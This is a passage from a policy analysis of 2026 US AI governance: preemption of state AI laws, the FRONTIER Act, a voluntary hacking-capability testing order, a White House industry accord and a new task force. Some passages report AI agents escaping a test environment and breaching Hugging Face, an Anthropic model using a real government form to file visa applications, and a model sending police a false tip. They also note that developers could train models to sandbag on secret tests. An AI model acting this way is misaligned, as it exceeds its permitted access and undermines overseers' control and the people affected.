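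The funding conditions went further than the Action Plan's. States with onerous AI laws would lose their BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Agencies were also to consider limiting other discretionary grants to states that didn't pass such laws or, if they already had one, promised not to enforce it while they received the grant.

Section 8 told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. It exempted four subjects from their draft:

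- child safety
- computing and data-center infrastructure, apart from general reforms of permitting
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI
- other topics the administration might add later

The exemptions limit only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. The task force can still sue over a state's child-safety law.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, because it binds only the executive branch. Preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation based on one, and Congress had not passed a statute on frontier AI. If a state resists, a court has to decide. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws.

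The interstate commerce argument is also weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A court that followed this reasoning would be unlikely to strike down SB 53 just because it affects a company in Texas.

Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and the 2021 law that created BEAD attached no condition about AI. A state that lost money could sue on that ground. But the threat of losing money can work even if a court would reject it, because a legislature that needs the grants may weaken a bill rather than spend years in court.

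### The lawsuits so far

The administration took its first important court action on 24 April 2026, when it sought to join a suit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact", in which a neutral rule affects one race or sex more than another, and it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs.

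The Justice Department's argument was not that federal law overrides state law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on interstate commerce and that its press statement did not mention the task force. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, nevertheless described the filing as one of the task force's first visible actions. Jenner & Block also reports that the Commerce Department had not yet published its list of onerous laws, by then more than six weeks late. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that Colorado's was the only law the December order had singled out.

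The court has not decided the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge accepted a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general had jointly requested. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado cannot penalize violations that occur before the 14th day after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law.

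Colorado then replaced the law. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law relies on notices to consumers, explanations of decisions and human review, and it gives companies 90 days to correct violations. EPIC objected that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

The federal suit probably sped up Colorado's change to its AI law but did not start it. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* dates the main proposal for a narrower law to 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, and Colorado had already postponed the original law once. But the state had known since December that the president considered its law a target, and nobody can separate the effect of that threat from that of local business lobbying.

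The pause also covers the replacement, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. Colorado's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write the rules, and xAI has 28 days after that to ask for an injunction, so a ruling before 2027 is very unlikely.

In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in another case, against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that a federal judge was considering whether to suspend the ban. In this suit the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in someone else's case, rather than joining as a party (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

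The Federal Trade Commission did try to use preemption. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's to the extent that they conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that Colorado had repealed its law by then. EPIC told the commission that the agency had no power to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute, and courts do not have to accept that reading.

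The order has thus had little effect on the laws that matter most for frontier safety. Neither lawsuit concerns them, and the equal-protection argument against Colorado would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with race or sex. A free-speech challenge to SB 53's disclosure rules would be more likely to succeed, since the order raises compelled disclosure. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress passed a statute.

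The threat has not stopped state legislatures either. In June, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. The Justice Department has since created another AI task force, but it targets people who misuse the technology. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

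### Three years without state laws

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that section 8 had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the same day that the framework offered little protection and would promote dangerous systems.

The first detailed bill came from the House. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The 269-page draft covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards, but its central part was a trade between the states and the largest developers.

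The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, large frontier developers would have to report on their models and submit to independent audits. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and set civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). Developers would gain a single set of rules, and the public would gain mandatory audits, which SB 53 does not require. The time limit would protect the states, because their powers would return unless Congress renewed the ban.

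Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, argued in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, that fifty state laws would make America fall behind China while doing little for consumers. Houchin also said the draft left states free to protect children. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, disagreed, arguing in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child-safety and civil-rights laws for nothing in return.

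Much of their disagreement arises because a model's development is hard to separate from its use. For example, a state might require a chatbot to refuse sexual conversations with minors. That rule governs use, but the developer may have to train the model differently to comply, and a court could then treat it as a rule about development.

Safety groups objected for other reasons. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and describes an advertising campaign against the draft. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it in that form. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

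### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the central part of the draft over seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Houchin cited the escape as the kind of incident that developers should not be able to keep private.

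The FRONTIER Act uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations and sorts developers by size, measured by total revenue and total spending on AI development over the previous three years. Larger developers must also meet the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained a model above the threshold, or has begun to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
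| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; have an independent audit every year; register with the government; report on risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organization to judge its precautions at least every six months |

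A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verification organizations and receive the reports. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, counts stolen model weights and loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies that broke the reporting or verification rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

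The bill's strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped someone build a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

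Of these federal proposals, this one comes closest to the regulator that some transition plans require, but it falls short because developers would not need permission before release. The verification organization could find a company's precautions inadequate and recommend corrections, but it could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary.

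The bill also counts precautions as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it sets no maximum for that risk. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could therefore argue for accepting a considerable risk.

The same section would make emergency orders under the act the only way for the president or any other federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done when it forced an Anthropic model offline in June. Developers would get a hearing, where the government would bear the burden of proof, and could challenge a final order in court.

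In the same week, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give emergency powers to a different department, Homeland Security. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most advanced systems would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the department could order them to use it. A proposed ban on superintelligence, which other members introduced in September, would go much further than either bill.

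### A narrower but permanent preemption

The FRONTIER Act gave the states more room than the June draft, which would have covered state laws on model development in general. The new bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

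The narrower bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, as did the LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock, according to press material on Capitol Releases. The Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, also supported it. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomed the tighter deadlines and new enforcement powers. However, the bill's summary lists no whistleblower protection, which the June draft had included.

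Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still objected to the preemption clause, partly because states would lose their powers immediately while the federal system would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support this. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and write the licensing rules, so a company might have nobody to report an incident to in the first six months. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verification organization after the government licensed the first suitable one, so mandatory verification could begin 18 months or more after the bill became law. The gap may be smaller, because a court could decide that SB 53's existing duties are not "new" and so fall outside the clause, but the sponsors plainly intended the clause to reach them.

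ARI also warned that courts could apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The text gives some support to this concern, because its definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic harm. A state rule requiring makers of medical software to report dangerous errors could therefore be challenged. Congress could fix this by adding a few words.

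The lack of a time limit is harder to fix because the sponsors dropped the limit as part of the new bargain. The June draft would have blocked a wide range of state laws for three years, while the FRONTIER Act would block a narrower range permanently. If the federal system worked badly, only another act of Congress could restore the states' powers.

The states would keep a role in enforcement, but the federal government could pause their cases. A state attorney general could choose to receive the reports and sue companies that broke the rules. If the US attorney general then sued the same company over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration could therefore protect a developer by suing it and pursuing the case slowly.

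### The November revision

Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a new outline that included "floor preemption". A federal law would set a minimum standard and override weaker state laws, but states could keep stricter ones.

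The change addresses most of ARI's complaints. California could keep SB 53 and add to it while the federal system developed, and a weak federal rule would no longer limit the states. But the change also removes much of what developers would have gained from the original trade. A company would have to meet the federal standard and then the strictest state standard on each subject, so the states would again set the most demanding rules. Houchin and other Republicans had backed the earlier versions mainly to prevent that kind of patchwork.

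Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stricter. The comparison is easy for ordinary incident reports, which California's law allows 15 days to file and the FRONTIER Act 72 hours. It is harder when a state requires audits less often but gives the auditors more access. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide. If the under secretary did, a hostile administration could declare state laws weaker and displace them one at a time. If courts did, companies might wait years for an answer.

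### The money behind preemption

The dispute over state laws also became a campaign issue. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors a light national standard over separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta funded separate committees that focused on state elections.

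Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival network, Public First. It backs candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards, and it opposes preemption unless Congress adopts strong protections of its own. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to an affiliated organization, Public First Action.

The industry was therefore divided, much as it had been over preemption in its comments on the Action Plan. Both networks support some kind of federal standard, but they disagree about how much Congress should require of developers before it overrides state laws. Companies on either side can have commercial reasons for their funding as well as convictions, since a company that already publishes its safety tests loses little if the law makes its competitors do the same.

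### The new Congress

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again.

The result makes Congress much less likely to ban state laws with nothing in return, as the 2025 moratorium would have, because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. It does not guarantee strong federal regulation, because President Trump can veto any bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects these conditions to favor a light law that deals with the main concerns, since many new members want heavier rules and the administration does not.

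A compromise would need to include something the president wants, most obviously preemption, and Trahan's revision would give up most of it. Supporters of state laws can also wait, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain law as long as Congress passes nothing and the courts do not intervene. Companies that want a single national standard would still not have one.

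## The voluntary testing order of 2026 and the September accord

While Congress argued over the FRONTIER Act, the White House made its own arrangements with frontier developers. No statute backed them, so most depend on the companies' consent. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government test their strongest models early. In September six companies promised to regulate themselves, and in October President Trump set up a task force to work out how the government should handle AI.

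### The hacking models of spring 2026

By the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could find software weaknesses at scale. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that US officials worried people would use such models to break the software behind banks, hospitals and energy networks.

This danger gave an administration that disliked safety rules a reason to want early access. If defenders get a model that can find flaws in hospital software a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair the flaws before attackers know about them. The government also has its own hackers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies are to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive operations. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes a more skeptical argument for testing,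 that the companies have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how powerful their models are, so the government should be able to check for itself.

Officials disagreed about how far the government should go in vetting new AI models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Executives and officials would have designed the process together, and the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. The White House cyber office, under Sean Cairncross, was drafting a separate framework that would have made the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Other officials wanted the government to see new models before release but have no power to block them. Their view prevailed.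 It was closer to that of Trump, who has opposed efforts to slow AI development, arguing that restrictions could help China.

The White House planned a signing for 21 May but cancelled it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The shorter period means less delay for companies whose rivals release new models every few weeks, but it also gives testers less time to draw out a model's abilities, so they are more likely to miss something.

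The order's opening paragraphs reflect the compromise. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president credits American success to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

### How the order works

The order gave agencies 60 days to build the testing scheme. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) calls this timeline accelerated. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work and must consult the Commerce Department through NIST.

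These agencies first had to create a classified benchmark to test models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the order lets the director choose the threshold but does not settle who decides whether an individual model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as letting the director do both.

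The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order sets no minimum gap between that release and the public one.

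Trusted partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define who qualifies, though it elsewhere mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access to the strongest models is commercially valuable, so the lack of criteria could allow favoritism.

Section 3(c) disclaims any power to require a license, preclearance or permit for new models, but the disclaimer applies only to that section. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing statutory powers, including export controls, which the government used later that month to force an Anthropic model offline.

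The order provides no new money and creates no rights enforceable in court. A company whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue under the order and would need a separate contract.

### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose an imaginary company, Alder, finishes training a model called Heron on 1 March 2027 and suspects that it is unusually good at hacking. The threshold is secret, so Alder asks whether Heron is covered. Government testers run the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides that Heron passes the threshold.

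Alder wants to give Heron to trusted partners on 15 April, so the government can have it from 16 March. Before the partners get access, the testers discover that Heron can break into a program that many banks use. Alder and the government choose several banks and the program's maker as partners. From 15 April the partners use Heron to search their own systems for flaws. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to keep organizations from duplicating searches and to decide which repairs are most urgent. Alder later releases Heron to the public on a date it chooses.

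Alder could have avoided this process by not requesting it. If the testers had found Heron alarming, they could have urged a delay, and Alder could have refused without violating the order. A version of Heron that was poor at hacking but gave expert help in making a virus would not have been covered, since the benchmark measures only hacking. The framework also does little to constrain a model that Alder keeps for its own use, because the access period is counted back from a planned release. Some of the transition plans' worst cases involve such a model escaping control inside the company that built it.

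A company would have reasons to cooperate that the order does not mention. It may want federal contracts, and it knows what happened to Anthropic. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was "truly voluntary after all" among the open questions.

### The framework finished in August

The clearinghouse, which would bring together AI developers and operators of essential services, was due on 2 July, but the White House did not announce it until mid-July. Officials met the framework's deadline of 1 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that they finished it weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, including Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI agents broke into.

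On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

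By then a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so most of the companies that had read the rules were large. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

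Secrecy is much easier to defend for the test questions than for the procedures. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the designation. The order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not use that word for the framework. The government could publish how a company applies, how long agencies take to answer and how partners are chosen without revealing the tests.

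The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes if the agency both writes the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, since they take no money from the developers and already have secure facilities. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would do more to separate writing the standard from applying it than to provide an outside check, because the research centers work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

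### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" and hosted technology executives at the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which accepted the Biden administration's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign. The text is one page long, plus a signature page.

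Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure its models do not hack into systems.
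- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and sees that the company corrects what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

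The accord goes beyond the 2023 commitments in some ways. The commitments asked for independent testing of models, while the accord asks for an audit of the company's own controls and makes directors responsible for the results. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's board committee of independent directors would have given such warnings another route.

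The findings go to the board, whereas the 2023 commitments included sharing information about risks with governments. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and its single page leaves little room to define an independent auditor or an adequate control. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, which apparently let him claim a serious commitment while still opposing new rules. In practice, a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a company that falsely advertised compliance, but only under its existing power to pursue companies that deceive consumers.

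After the signing, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the matter settled, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president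 and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. According to the American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026), Trump's aim is that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting its interests.

Its first case came within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes another episode, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to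 the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they did not cite a law that would let them punish late notice. For now, companies have firmer duties under California's SB 53, which sets legal deadlines for such reports.

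At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, Semafor, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third is closer to the transition plans' main concern than anything in the June order.

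Michael is to design a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). One such organization in finance is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its rules have force because brokers generally have to belong to it by law and a federal agency supervises it. Without a similar statute, companies could leave an AI equivalent.

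The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider tricks the model with planted instructions. The guidance also covers near-misses, and the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

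This definition gives companies a federal description of what to report. It covers the danger of a model acting against its operator's wishes, which the institute's 2025 mandate and the June order had both left out. Hoefer points out that companies still have a reason to report less than they know, because a candid account of what failed and when engineers noticed could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A voluntary system has no obvious way to solve this problem unless Congress protects the reports from use in court.

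### Comparison with the Biden reporting requirement

| | Biden reporting requirement, 2023 to 2025 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, including planned ones, and owners of very large computing clusters | Models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, if their developers take part |
| Compulsion | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
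| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results and cluster locations | The model itself, for up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| Secrecy | Public rules and threshold, confidential reports | Secret threshold, unpublished framework, confidential access |
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and evasion of human control | Hacking |
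| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The 2026 order is stronger on one row. Government testers who have a model in their hands can discover abilities that its developer missed.

In the other rows, the Biden requirement gave the government more, most importantly advance warning of large training runs. The voluntary scheme cannot provide that warning because it begins only when a developer asks to take part.

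### Whether this is a return to safety policy

Federal AI policy in 2026 can be read as a return to Biden's approach. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to remove Biden's measures on advanced AI, but in 2026 he asked to see the strongest models before their release. The Arms Control Association's analysis *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts the new policy with the hands-off approach of the Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order. By October, federal documents covered biological risk, alignment and loss of control as well as hacking. Judged by subject matter alone, most of Biden's agenda was back in place.

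Those who see no return to safety policy note that none of these arrangements lets the government make a developer submit a model, accept an audit or report an incident. The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, toward AI security, or protecting systems from outside threats. A Fudan University commentary (2026), published in China, concludes that the administration kept its preference for innovation and light regulation in the June documents.

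In June, three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which both the commentary and the Congressional Research Service discuss. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It requires their systems to be controllable, but it also rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which had survived the revocations of January 2025.

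The skeptics have the better argument on the law, because the administration has not restored the government's legal right to know what developers are building. A company can withhold that information today without breaking any federal AI rule.

The June action against Anthropic fits neither account well. Within weeks of disclaiming any licensing power, the administration suspended a model that companies and the public were using, which went further than anything the Biden order allowed. It acted under export controls, without a published standard from which other developers could learn what to avoid. The government can therefore take a dangerous model away from its users, but companies can't predict when it will do so, and nothing obliges it to act when it should.

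## How long executive policy on AI lasts

Apart from the bills in Congress, every federal measure described so far came from the executive branch, so a president or a department could change it without a vote in Congress. A transition plan may need its rules to hold for ten or twenty years. The six measures have only a short record, but political scientists have studied thousands of older orders.

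### Six measures and their dates

For measures still in place, the count of days runs to 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Legal form | Made | Undone or changed | Days in force | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (14110) | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 | Order 14179, which had no reporting duty |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within a department | November 2023 | New mandate 3 June 2025; third name in autumn 2026 | About 570 under the first mandate | The same office, with a narrower list of risks |
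| AI diffusion rule | Agency regulation | 13 January 2025 | Withdrawal announced 13 May 2025; removed 19 November 2026 | 675 on the books, none enforced | Deals with single countries, then the November 2026 chip rule |
| AI Action Plan | Policy document, with three executive orders | 23 July 2025 | Still in place, with additions | 500 | Nothing |
| Order against state AI laws (14365) | Executive order | 11 December 2025 | Still in force | 359 | Nothing; Congress has passed no preemption law |
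| Voluntary testing order (14409) | Executive order | 2 June 2026 | Still in force | 186 | Nothing; the September accord added to it |

The Biden order lasted 448 days, partly because President Biden signed it late in the third year of his only term and President Trump revoked it on the day he took office. Trump signed the testing order earlier in his own term. If his successor revokes it on 20 January 2029, it will have lasted 963 days.

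The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations longer but had no practical effect. The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal on the rule's 120th day, two days before exporters had to comply, then left the text in the regulations for another 555 days. *Swept Away* (Rudalevige, 2026), a study of the second Trump administration's early directives, found that several orders likewise declared regulations void without the legal process for repealing them. That process protects a rule's text but does little once the agency has stopped enforcing it.

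The ages of the last three measures are a poor guide to how long they will last, because all three come from President Trump and none has yet been in force under a president who opposes it.

### What outlasted the orders

Parts of Biden's policy survived the change of government, most clearly the AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in August 2024. They ran for about 20 months, longer than the executive order that had led to the institute's creation, before the Commerce Department renegotiated them. Nobody had a strong reason to end them, although voluntary agreements look like the government's weakest instrument. The companies gained expert testers and could ignore their advice.

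The institute's scientists worked for NIST, so revoking the order did not abolish their jobs. Without them, an administration that wanted models tested for hacking ability would have had to hire similar people. Rudalevige likewise argues that if a future president rescinds Trump's orders, that alone will not bring back lost expertise.

Usefulness to national security also helped some policies last. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick indicated in June 2025 that renaming the AI Safety Institute did not mean abandoning safety concerns, although he accused earlier officials of using national security as a pretext for regulation. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum lasted 501 days longer than his AI order, until President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

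Support in both parties protected the institute from outright closure. In the summer of 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd and Democratic representative Ro Khanna both wrote to the administration to complain about its treatment of the institute. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would write the institute's functions into law and let the commerce secretary study whether to make it a separate agency.

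Money and powers granted by Congress last longest. The Export Control Reform Act remained in force after the diffusion rule ended, and the administration used the same powers in November 2026 to write its own limits on remote access to chips. The testing order has less of this support. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

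These advantages did not save the reporting duty for frontier developers, which had a national security purpose and rested on a 1950 statute. Unlike the surviving testing program, it compelled companies to act, and the new administration was trying to end such requirements. Limits on chip sales to China also bind companies, but they survived in weakened form because many members of Congress from both parties want them. A rule that companies have to obey therefore seems to need political defenders, and the reporting duty had few.

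One detail of the Biden order, its compute threshold, did find a more durable home in California's SB 53.

### How often presidents revoke earlier orders

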